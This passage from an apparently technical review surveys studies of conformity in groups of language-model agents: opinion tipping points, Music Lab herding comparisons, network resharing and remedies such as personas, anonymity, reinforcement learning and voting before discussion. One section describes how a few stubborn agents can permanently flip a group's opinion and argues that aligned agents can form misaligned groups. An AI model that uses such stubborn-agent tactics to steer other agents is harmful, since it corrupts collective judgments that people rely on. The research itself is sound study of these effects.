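When B's support is below about 60 per cent, an agent's chance of choosing B is lower than that support, so B loses ground and the group moves to A. Above that tipping point, B gains ground until it reaches 96.5 per cent. A group that starts with 70 per cent of its agents on B therefore ends up almost unanimous for B, although every member leans towards A. In a finite group, chance could eventually push B's support below the tipping point, but this can take a very long time.

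A group can remain on the disfavoured opinion only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the leaning is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is 0.266. Agents with a leaning just below the limit choose A about 74 per cent of the time when their peers are evenly split, so even a fairly strong preference does not guarantee that the group will return to it. Choi and colleagues' constant-expectation model lacks this effect because its agents respond in proportion to their peers' answers, whereas a β above 1 exaggerates the majority.

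The same equations give the number of stubborn agents, who always say B, needed to move a group from A to B. Suppose a group of 50 with the values above has settled on A, with about 99 per cent support. Adding 14 stubborn agents is not quite enough to move it, but adding 15 pushes it past its tipping point. If those 15 then leave, the original 50 stay on B because their own choices now keep it in the majority.

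De Marzo and colleagues observed this persistence in groups of Gemma 3 27B agents. The agents favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started from an even split. When 35 stubborn agents joined and supported the other side without arguing for it, the group switched to that side and stayed there after they left. On renewable versus non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left, because its leaning was too strong for a second stable state to exist.

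The researchers also tested the formula on 20 randomly selected opinion pairs per model, starting each group with 95 per cent of its agents on the disfavoured side. The limit on h separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of opinion pairs fell within the limit, compared with about 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini. In tests with 20 to 500 agents, the pull towards the majority stayed the same or grew slightly as groups got larger, while the leaning tended to shrink. Larger groups may therefore get stuck on the disfavoured side more easily, a different result from the limit on coordination in the earlier study.

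De Marzo and colleagues conclude that individually aligned agents can form misaligned groups. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because they estimated the leaning h from prompts that showed the agent a group. This estimate describes how an agent behaves among divided peers, which may differ from how it behaves alone. Hiding an agent's own earlier opinion may also exaggerate the majority's influence, as Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest. Small changes in prompt wording also moved some opinion pairs across the limit, so the percentages above depend partly on the wording.

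### Forty-eight songs and a human comparison

Unlike those two studies, an October 2026 study by Hashemi and colleagues compared its groups with people in a similar setting. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Music Lab's participants listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and others didn't. The researchers ran two versions of the experiment. Participants who saw the counts were shown the songs in random positions in the first version and in order of downloads in the second. In both versions, these participants were split into eight separate groups, each with its own counts, so the researchers could check whether the same songs became hits in every group.

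The language-model version tested 13 models. Each model had one group of 1,440 agents that saw no counts and 16 groups of 720 that did, for a total of 168,480 agents across all models. Eight of the 16 groups saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first. The study measured herding with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a song's share of the recommendations in a group that saw counts and q is its share in the group that didn't. The divergence is zero when the shares are identical.

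On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure when the songs were in random order and about four times when they were in order of popularity. With the popularity order, GPT-5 herded about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B's divergence was more than eight times the human figure.

Parallel groups of the same model also produced different hits. With songs in random order, the hits were less predictable for all 13 models than for people. With the most popular songs first, they were slightly more predictable for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for people, and less predictable for the other ten models. Parallel groups of the more capable models, which herded less, also differed less relative to the group without counts (rank correlations of about −0.73 with songs in order of popularity and −0.72 in random order).

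The next table shows how closely a song's popularity, when the list was ordered by popularity, correlated with two measures: its share of recommendations among agents that saw no counts, and its share among the first 30 agents in the same group.

| | Share without counts | Share among the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.69 | 0.88 |
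| Average of eight other models | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

For Gemma 3 4B, the agents' independent judgments were almost unrelated to which songs became popular, while the first 30 agents determined the ranking nearly perfectly. Copies of one model have similar tastes, so any 30 of them are a good sample of what the rest will like, and a high figure in the last column is not by itself evidence of herding. GPT-5's two figures are close, so most of its later choices might have been the same without the counts.

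Human groups partly corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each group's choices into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the ranking from people who saw no counts. When songs were listed by popularity, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66, and it rose in 15 of the 16 human groups across both kinds of list. Among the language models, the changes went in both directions and averaged close to zero when the list followed popularity. Models that stayed near their independent rankings had little to correct, but this can't explain the result for models that had moved far from theirs. Longer runs might have shown some correction.

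The human and language-model experiments differ in several ways that could affect the comparison:

- The agents read the titles and lyrics of newly generated songs, whereas people heard recordings by real bands.
- They recommended songs to others, whereas people downloaded songs for themselves.
- They had to examine exactly four songs, whereas people chose how many to sample and averaged slightly under four.
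- When the order was random, they saw a list, whereas people saw a grid.

Some of these choices clearly affect the results. When the researchers let agents examine 12 songs instead of four, the average divergence with songs in order of popularity fell from 1.19 to 0.75. People were also much more inclined than most models to pick songs near the top of a list, even when the order was random. Part of the human herding in lists ordered by popularity may have been a response to position. If so, the results for those lists understate how much more sensitive the models were to the counts themselves. The ratios of nine and four suggest that most of these models herded more than people did, but they shouldn't be read as estimates of how much more susceptible the models are. Hashemi and colleagues say that settling the point would require a matched experiment with people.

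The effect of ability seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues' finding that larger models within a family tended to follow the majority more strongly, although that trend was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. The tasks may explain the difference. When an agent sees only a list of names and opinions, a more capable model may respond to that list more faithfully. An agent given song lyrics can form its own judgment, and a more capable model may rely on that judgment more. Questions with right answers are closer to the lyrics task when the model knows the subject, which fits Hussain and Nielbo's finding that accurate models yielded less on exams. Greater ability might not make a model yield less on a question it can't answer.

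### Measuring an agent alone and measuring its response

A developer can test one model at a time for what it chooses without peers and for how that choice changes with what its peers say. In these experiments, Gemma 3 4B's independent recommendations barely predicted what its groups would recommend, and the first choice between "her" and "his" did not indicate how the four models' groups would differ. The full set of responses did predict the groups in the word game, because it contained everything the simulation needed.

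If an agent's choice depends only on its prompt, and researchers have measured that choice for every prompt the agent can receive, a simulated agent is statistically the same as a live one. Agreement between simulated and live groups therefore mainly confirms that the measurement left nothing out. Baumann and Starnini (2026) make this point about their own results in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, then show what happens when the measurement does leave something out.

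In their simulations, 1,000 agents running a small open model, Mistral 7B, decided whether to reshare a political post. Each agent followed some of the others and learned how many of them had shared the post. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared it, the probability that the agent would reshare it was at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The proportion is 20% in both cases, so a single curve based on proportions, like the one for P(m), can't describe these agents.

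Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves into one and used it to predict how far each post would spread. For three of the four posts, the average curve made the post spread too easily on every network. For the fourth, about gun ownership, it made the post spread too easily on two kinds of network but underestimated the final spread on the sparsest one by up to half the population. A standard correction could not fix these errors, because their direction depended on the post. The detailed curves predicted the live groups well, with small deviations for two posts.

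When agents in a debate see different numbers of peers, a developer who measures how an agent responds to two wrong peers out of ten cannot assume it will respond the same way to one out of five.

The network study also shows why a single yielding rate can understate what happens over several exposures. Its agents got another chance to share a post each time one more of the accounts they followed did so. The probability that an agent has shared it after m such chances is

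1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ),

where f₁ is the probability of sharing it at the first chance, f₂ at the second, and so on. With probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the total is about 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the agents don't remember earlier decisions and can't undo a share. Debating agents usually do see their earlier answers and can switch back, so it would not apply to them unchanged.

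Measuring agents while they interact is another way to avoid leaving something out. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had 12 copies of Llama-3.1-8B meet in pairs and decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, with a reward for matching. They estimated how an agent responds to its memory of earlier meetings both by showing invented histories to a single agent and by using records of the group's ordinary interactions. On a borderline alert, the estimate from invented histories predicted an average dismissal rate that was 0.18 too high. The estimate from the records predicted the average to within 0.008 after the researchers replaced some agents with ones that always gave the same answer. It also correctly predicted that the group would return to roughly its earlier average once those agents were removed.

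Forecasting these averages was easier than an error of 0.008 suggests. The observed averages ranged only from 0.61 to 0.68, so a constant guess of 0.65 would have been within 0.05 every time. Still, the failure of the invented histories suggests that an experimenter who scripts the peers can vary the number on each side and miss features of the histories that agents create for each other.

### From opinions to questions with right answers

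Ordinary debates lack several features that make it possible to calculate how these groups behave. One is that every agent in each of these groups runs the same model. Predicting a mixed group requires measuring responses separately for each model, and perhaps for each combination of models, since Ko and colleagues' results suggest that agents may find arguments from their own model family more persuasive.

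The choices are also very simple. There were 1,365 possible memories to test with two words and five remembered meetings, and there would be 1,118,481 with four options, as in most multiple-choice exams.

An agent's responses can't be measured completely when its peers give arguments, because there is no limit to what a peer might write. The same number of peers can produce very different responses depending on what they write. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, a single peer was more persuasive when it added plausible reasoning to its wrong answer. The verdicts of the safety panel that flagged every harmless item were easier to calculate from its members' error rates because the members all read the same fixed message and never answered each other.

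The agents' starting positions also matter more when a question has a right answer. In the opinion experiments, all copies of a model shared one leaning, and an agent's previous opinion had no effect on its next one. In a debate, copies of a model can disagree because one has solved the problem and another has made a mistake. The agent that solved it may be harder to sway, and its argument may be more convincing.

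*Physics of Agents* is the closest these methods have come to debate. In it, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) recorded 9,600 groups of 32 agents over eight rounds of messages, with each message stating a position and one reason. Two thirds of the questions were competition maths problems with two possible answers, and the rest were political statements. The agents ran small models such as GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fitted a model in which each agent is influenced by its neighbours and has a leaning of its own, much as in the curve for P(m).

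On the maths problems, majorities switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. In the fitted model, agents with the correct answer had more influence than agents with the wrong one. This asymmetry, which the constant-expectation model excludes, suggests that the reasons carried some useful information. However, these agents had an unusual advantage over identical agents with identical prompts, because each had seen the worked solution to a different maths problem and so brought different knowledge to the question.

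El and colleagues could predict how groups would behave on questions their model had not been fitted to, given only the agents' initial opinions. But they estimated the pulls by watching other groups debate rather than by testing agents one at a time. Their success shows that group behaviour follows regular patterns, but not whether a developer could find those patterns without running any groups.

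Better predictions of individual agents don't always give better predictions of the group. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, reanalysed 9,455 of these groups. Adding the neighbours' opinions improved the prediction of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but the benefit for the group forecast depended on the conditions. Forecasting the group is difficult partly because a simulation has to use its own predictions as inputs, so early errors affect all later predictions.

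Even within one round, a method that is more accurate for each agent can be less accurate for the group's average. Suppose one method misjudges each of 32 agents' probabilities by about 10 points in random directions, while another is off by only 3 points but always in the same direction. The first method's errors largely cancel out in the average, which is typically off by 10/√32, or about 1.8 points. The second method's average is still off by 3 points.

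Another obstacle is the number of model calls required. The responses depend on the question, so they have to be measured again for each one, and Baumann and Starnini needed about two million calls per post. That may be worthwhile for a population too large to run repeatedly, or for comparing many possible networks. But a debate among five agents with two rounds after their first answers takes only 15 calls, so a developer could run it a thousand times with 15,000 calls.

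## What reduces harmful conformity, and what it costs

A developer whose agents keep abandoning correct answers during debate can try to make them less easily swayed. Any such remedy needs one test of whether agents resist peers who are wrong and another of whether they still accept correction from peers who are right. An instruction to ignore all peers, if the agents obeyed it, would pass the first test but fail the second, and the developer would be paying for a debate that changes no answers.

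How much each test matters depends on the group. Suppose five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and wrong agents all give the same answer. A given agent is right while its four peers are wrong 0.13 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.2⁴), and wrong while all four are right 8.2 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.8⁴). Losing some receptivity therefore lowers an individual agent's accuracy far more than gaining the same amount of resistance raises it. Shared errors make unanimous wrong peers more common, and on questions that most agents get wrong, resistance matters more than receptivity.

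### Six methods and one line

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* applies both tests to six methods. Hussain and Nielbo showed each of 23 models four wrong peers on questions it had answered correctly, and four correct peers on questions it had answered wrongly. With none of the methods applied, the models kept 74.9 per cent of their correct MMLU answers and accepted 59.6 per cent of the corrections. On SimpleQA, where they could do little to check an answer, they kept 17.8 per cent of their correct answers and accepted 94.3 per cent of the corrections.

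The table shows how each method changed the two rates, in percentage points. The first four methods come from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues.

| Method | What it changes | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One peer gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question distillation | The model should focus on the question and ignore how peers framed their answers | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
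| Empowered persona | The system prompt describes a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | The model should reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored reconsideration | The model should change its answer only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | The model works through the question before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

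The first five methods require an immediate answer. Hussain and Nielbo plotted resistance and receptivity for these methods and the untreated baseline, and the six points lay close to a downward-sloping line on each set of questions (R² of 0.88 on MMLU, 0.80 on GPQA and 0.90 on SimpleQA). On MMLU the slope is about −0.5, so a gain of one point in resistance goes with a loss of roughly two points in receptivity. Six averages are not many for fitting a line, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two sets, so averaging did not create the pattern.

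Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model answering immediately can base its answer only on its own leaning and its peers' statements. Right and wrong peers word their answers identically, so an instruction that makes the model discount wrong peers also makes it discount right ones.

The methods still differ in how much receptivity they lose for each point of resistance they gain. On MMLU, question distillation lost 5.8 points of receptivity and gained 5.1 of resistance, while reflection lost nearly two points of receptivity for each point of resistance. Question distillation's resistance is about 2 points above the fitted line, so the line describes a strong tendency rather than a strict limit. Devil's advocate was unreliable as well as weak, since it lowered resistance on MMLU in 14 of the 23 models.

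Hussain and Nielbo designed anchored reconsideration to improve both rates, and they treat its failure as strong evidence for the trade-off. But their test made it hard for the method to succeed. The prompt did not show the model its earlier answer, and it allowed only a one-letter reply, so the model could not write down the "specific reason" it was supposed to find. The same instruction might do better if the model could reason before answering.

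### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning was the only method that raised both averages on MMLU, but neither increase was distinguishable from zero. The result became clearer when Hussain and Nielbo divided the 57 subjects by whether a model can work out the answer or has to remember it.

| MMLU subjects | Resistance, immediate answer | Resistance, reasoning | Receptivity, immediate answer | Receptivity, reasoning |
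|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 derivable, such as physics and formal logic | 70.7% | 77.9% | 62.9% | 72.5% |
| 37 recall, such as history and anatomy | 76.3% | 77.1% | 57.9% | 56.7% |

On SimpleQA, where there is nothing to derive, reasoning raised resistance by 5.9 points and lowered receptivity by 7.3, much like the other methods. It also had no special benefit on GPQA. A model could in principle derive the answers to many GPQA questions, but these models got most of them wrong and probably seldom completed the derivation.

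Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects into derivable and recall after they had noticed the pattern. A second rater, who knew only the written criterion, agreed on 56 of the 57 subjects, and the contrast appeared in both halves of the subject list. These checks show that the criterion is clear, but not that the result would recur on another benchmark. The size of the gain in receptivity on derivable subjects is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

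Another problem with the word "receptivity" is that peers may not have caused some of the corrections it covers. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, and the experiment has no condition in which they reasoned without peers. A model that first got a physics problem wrong might have solved it by reasoning alone, but the experiment would still count this as accepting a correction.

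This may also explain why Qu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They had four smaller models reason step by step both before and after seeing six peers. When the peers were unanimously wrong, the harmful rate fell from 63.9 to 36.5 per cent, but the beneficial rate also fell, whether the peers were mixed or all correct. In this design, a model corrects the errors it can by reasoning before it sees the peers, so the errors that remain are presumably harder to correct afterwards. Hussain and Nielbo kept the same questions in both conditions, so they counted the easier corrections too.

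Qu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could also be true. A model's first round of reasoning stays in the conversation, so if that reasoning led to a wrong answer, the model may keep following it even when all six peers give the right one. When all six peers were right, models that had reasoned kept their wrong first answers more often than models that had not. Hussain and Nielbo's models reasoned only once, so they had no earlier reasoning to follow.

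Qu and colleagues also tried asking the model to reconsider after it had seen its peers' answers and given a second answer. The rate of harmful conformity fell from 63.9 to 41.2 per cent and that of beneficial conformity from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent, a reduction of a little over a third in each. The extra step mostly returned models to their first answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Hiding who said what

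A standard debate prompt shows an agent its own last reply as "your most recent opinion" and the other replies as other agents' opinions. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, instead used an anonymous prompt that lists all the replies, including the agent's own, in random order as opinions "from agents".

The method extends the model of debate in *Debate or Vote*, by the same researchers, in which every answer an agent reads adds 1 to that answer's weight. Here the agent's own answer adds w(own) and a peer's answer adds w(peer). Suppose the agent and its only peer disagree. Let a(own) and a(peer) be the weights that the agent gave the two answers before the round, and let A be its total weight afterwards. The probability that it then gives the peer's answer, called conformity, and the probability that it repeats its own, called obstinacy, are

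conformity = (a(peer) + w(peer)) / A

obstinacy = (a(own) + w(own)) / A.

Subtracting one from the other separates what the agent believed from the effect of the labels:

conformity − obstinacy = (a(peer) − a(own)) / A + (w(peer) − w(own)) / A.

Two copies of one model that disagree are equally likely to be on either side, so the first term should average zero. Anonymity should remove the second term by making the weights equal. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the difference between conformity and obstinacy with labels, minus the same difference without them:

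IBC = (w(peer) − w(own)) / A.

For example, suppose an agent starts with a weight of 3 on its own answer and 2 on its peer's. With labels, its own answer adds 1 and the peer's adds 3, so conformity is 5/9 and obstinacy 4/9. Without labels, each answer adds 2, and the two probabilities swap. Conformity minus obstinacy is therefore 1/9 with labels and −1/9 without, so the coefficient is 1/9 − (−1/9) = 2/9, which equals (3 − 1)/9. A positive coefficient means that the labels shift the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative one towards its own. The formula is exact only if removing the labels leaves the total weight A unchanged, as it does here.

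For each of five models, Choi and colleagues ran debates among five copies of the model, with each agent reading one peer's responses. The table shows the results averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Conformity minus obstinacy, with labels | Without labels | Identity Bias Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
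| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.01 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and both exceptions were for Mistral-7B. The largest coefficient, 0.584, was for Qwen2.5-32B on professional medicine. With labels, that model adopted its peer's answer in 80.0 per cent of disagreements and repeated its own in 19.2 per cent. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent. The averages don't show some departures from the theory, such as −0.157 for Llama without labels on the same benchmark.

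Kumaran and colleagues had found that hiding a model's earlier choice made it change its answer more often, which seems to be the opposite result. But they removed the choice from the prompt altogether, whereas Choi and colleagues kept the agent's earlier answer and reasoning and removed only the label that marked them as its own.

Anonymity seems to offer a better trade-off between preventing harmful switches and preserving corrections than most of the prompts that Hussain and Nielbo tested. For Qwen2.5-32B in medicine, the rate at which a right agent switched to a wrong answer after disagreeing with its peer fell by 64.3 per cent, while the rate of corrections fell by 14.9 per cent. This is one of the more favourable cases, but harmful switches generally fell by a larger proportion than corrections did.

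Even so, overall accuracy hardly changed. The published rates for this case are all multiples of 1/125, which suggests about 125 disagreements among the 1,360 agent-question pairs. Even a large improvement in so few cases would barely raise overall accuracy. Choi and colleagues also prove that no average gain should be expected in their model, because the expected belief stays constant whether the weights are equal or unequal. The proof relies on the model's assumption that a good argument carries no more weight than a bad one.

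Anonymity also does not remove the influence of a majority. When an agent disagrees with four peers and every answer has the same weight w, the peers' answers have a combined weight of 4w against the agent's own w. A unanimous wrong group would therefore remain persuasive, and much of the harmful conformity in experiments with scripted peers comes from such groups.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept its correct answer with identity labels but lost it without them. In four, the agent weighed the replies equally and settled on the wrong one. Anonymity can also hide useful information about who is reliable. In a debate on medical questions, it reduced conformity by a third, both to an agent with a doctor's persona and to a general assistant. This did no harm because the two were about equally accurate, but a real expert would also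 lose influence. Kasprova and colleagues instead improved their groups by telling agents which peers had been least sycophantic.

In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, Dietrich (2026) tested a related idea in TRUST, a pipeline that rates political statements. Three agents, instructed to be critical, balanced or charitable, score a statement's factual argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent sees the others' scores and reasons and may revise its own. Dietrich adapted the coefficient to measure how much more the scores move towards the peers' average when the prompt names the peers' models.

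| Agents | Names hidden between the three agents | Fact-checker's name hidden too |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.009 | +0.030 |
| All Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.018 | +0.037 |
| All GPT-5.2 | +0.003 | +0.087 |
| One of each | +0.003 | −0.031 |

A positive figure means agents moved more towards their peers when they could see the names. Dietrich concludes that the effects of different names cancel out, so hiding only some names conceals the bias. The data are too noisy to support this. None of the effects is statistically significant, and the two columns use separate runs of the same condition with all names visible. For the Gemini agents, those runs differed by 0.062, more than either effect in their row.

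TRUST is also a weak check on the earlier result because it hid different information. Its agents could no longer see which model each peer was, but they still knew which scores were their own. The statements also have no correct rating, so moving towards the peers' average is neither harmful nor beneficial.

### Personas, second looks and training

Weng and colleagues tried two remedies on BenchForm, the benchmark in which peers can build up a record before the final question. In one, they replaced the usual system prompt with a description of an independent thinker. In the other, they asked the model to double-check its answer. They measured independence as the share of correct solo answers that the model kept under both the Trust protocol, in which peers who had always been right answer the final question wrongly, and the Doubt protocol, in which peers who had always been wrong answer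 it correctly.

| Model | No remedy | Independent persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 28.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.6% | 68.6% |

Double-checking helped Llama3-70B even more, raising its independence to 68.5 per cent. Its rate of lost answers fell from 44.4 to 22.8 per cent under Trust and from 69.9 to 35.2 per cent under Doubt. For Qwen2-72B, the rate under Trust rose from 30.5 to 45.0 per cent, because the model tended to discard its own answer and join the majority. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, reflection lowered resistance in only 2 of the 23 models on MMLU, but their reflection step was a single sentence before the answer rather than a new turn after it.

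In BenchForm, the persona also made models less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the right one given by six peers. Weng and colleagues counted these switches as conformity. They acknowledge that following the group can be useful in such cases, but they present the lower conformity rates as a success. By Hussain and Nielbo's standard, part of the reduction is a loss of receptivity.

Training can change more than a prompt can. Song and colleagues compared the two on KAIROS, using the same five models as before. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce correct answers, and the questions used here included a history of earlier rounds and peers' replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each question, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. The table shows accuracy when peers were present.

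| Remedy | Average accuracy with peers |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% |
| Prompt to reflect and revise | 48.2% |
| Prompt describing an independent persona | 52.4% |
| Best form of reinforcement learning | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered resistance by 16.3 points and raised the beneficial rate by only 6.6 points. The models seem to have learned mainly to agree with their peers. Llama-3B's beneficial rate when peers gave the correct answer rose from 44.1 to 94.5 per cent, and Qwen2.5-7B kept every correct answer that its peers supported. When the peers chose a plausible wrong option, results got worse, sometimes falling below those of the untrained model.

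Reinforcement learning brought resistance back to within a point of the untrained models while keeping an improved beneficial rate, which avoided the usual trade-off. The best version rewarded only a correct final answer and let the model reason freely. Making the model stage a debate between two inner voices did not help. These models could reason before answering and had been trained to do so, which fits Hussain and Nielbo's result on derivable subjects. The gain may therefore come more from better problem-solving than from better judgment about peers.

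Song and colleagues worry that reinforcement learning reduced "robustness", which they define as the relative change in accuracy when peers appear. They describe the best trained version as comparable to the untrained models in one passage and as less robust in another. That version scored 65.6 per cent alone and 60.7 per cent with peers, a relative fall of 7.5 per cent. But a model that scored 50 per cent in both conditions would be perfectly robust by this measure and much less useful. Accuracy with peers matters more to a developer, though the 7.5 per cent fall shows that this training did not remove the harm done by wrong peers.

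### Protecting the agents most likely to yield

An instruction to be independent might have fewer drawbacks if only the agents about to make a harmful switch received it. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao and colleagues tried to identify those agents from nine features of the first round, none of which required knowing the right answer. They measured the predictions with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of the kind being predicted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other case, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.804 for predicting whether an agent would adopt a peer's answer, but only 0.661 for predicting whether the adoption would be harmful.

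The researchers then reran the 20 per cent of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer (1,040 of the 5,200 pairs) with a prompt that encouraged independence. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of adoption | Change in number of cases |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | −15 |
| Wrong to right | −22 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | −57 |

Accuracy among these agents fell by 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt blocked switches as intended, but more than half of those were from one wrong answer to another. Agents likely to yield tend to have few other agents agreeing with them, and agents in that position are often already wrong.

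The same approach seemed to work well when Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select agents. They took only agents that were right and had kept their answer in the no-peer control, then treated the 20% most at risk. Harmful adoption fell by 13.6 points and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. Since every agent in this test started out right, firmness could not block any switches from a wrong answer to a right one. As with the rule in *Debate or Vote* that let agents keep correct answers, the gain depends on information that a working system does not have.

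### Voting before the agents see each other

A developer can also collect the agents' votes before they read anything from each other, without changing the agents' dispositions. Peers then can't cause any harmful switches, which no prompt or training in the experiments above achieves. This method also doesn't require predicting which agents will yield. Agents can't correct each other before they vote, but the majority can still outvote an individual agent's mistakes.

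Which losses matter depends on whether one agent decides for the group or the group votes. In the example at the start of this section, an agent was wrong while its four peers were right 8.2 per cent of the time. If that agent decides for the group, rejecting its peers' correction makes the group's answer wrong, but in a vote the four peers outvote it anyway. Most of the remedies in this section were tested on one agent's answers, so the gains and losses measured do not translate directly into group accuracy.

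Voting first gives up the cases in which a correct minority would have persuaded the others. Hao and colleagues give some idea of how often that might happen. They took questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly and varied how many of four scripted peers gave the right answer.

| Correct peers among four | Agent ended up right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

In a group of five, exchange is most valuable to a wrong agent's group when two of its four peers are right, because one more correct vote then makes a majority. If three peers are right, the group already has a correct majority, and correcting the agent does not change the vote. If only one is right, the agent seldom accepts the correction, and the three peers who share a wrong answer would win the vote even if it did. The close split with two correct peers also makes the group vulnerable, because each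 of them faces up to three opponents and may switch first. In Hao and colleagues' actual debates, these gains and losses cancelled out, and private reconsideration produced the same group accuracy with fewer tokens.

A first vote also misses answers that no agent has reached alone, such as the gem count that one of Du and colleagues' agents worked out only after reading a peer's calculation. It doesn't protect against errors the agents already share or a misleading text they all read beforehand. It works only when a program can tell which answers are the same, which is easy for a multiple-choice letter but hard for a research plan.

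Developers can collect the votes first and open a discussion only when the agents disagree, which happened on about a fifth of the questions in Hao and colleagues' sample. Developers who keep the first votes can also check whether discussion improves on them, and stop using discussion where it does not.

A split vote gives no evidence about which side is right. Qu and colleagues recommend treating peers' answers as claims to check against the question rather than as votes. For example, an agent could run disputed code or look up a disputed date. Hussain and Nielbo expect such checks to raise both resistance and receptivity, even on recall questions where reasoning does not help, but they have not yet tested this.
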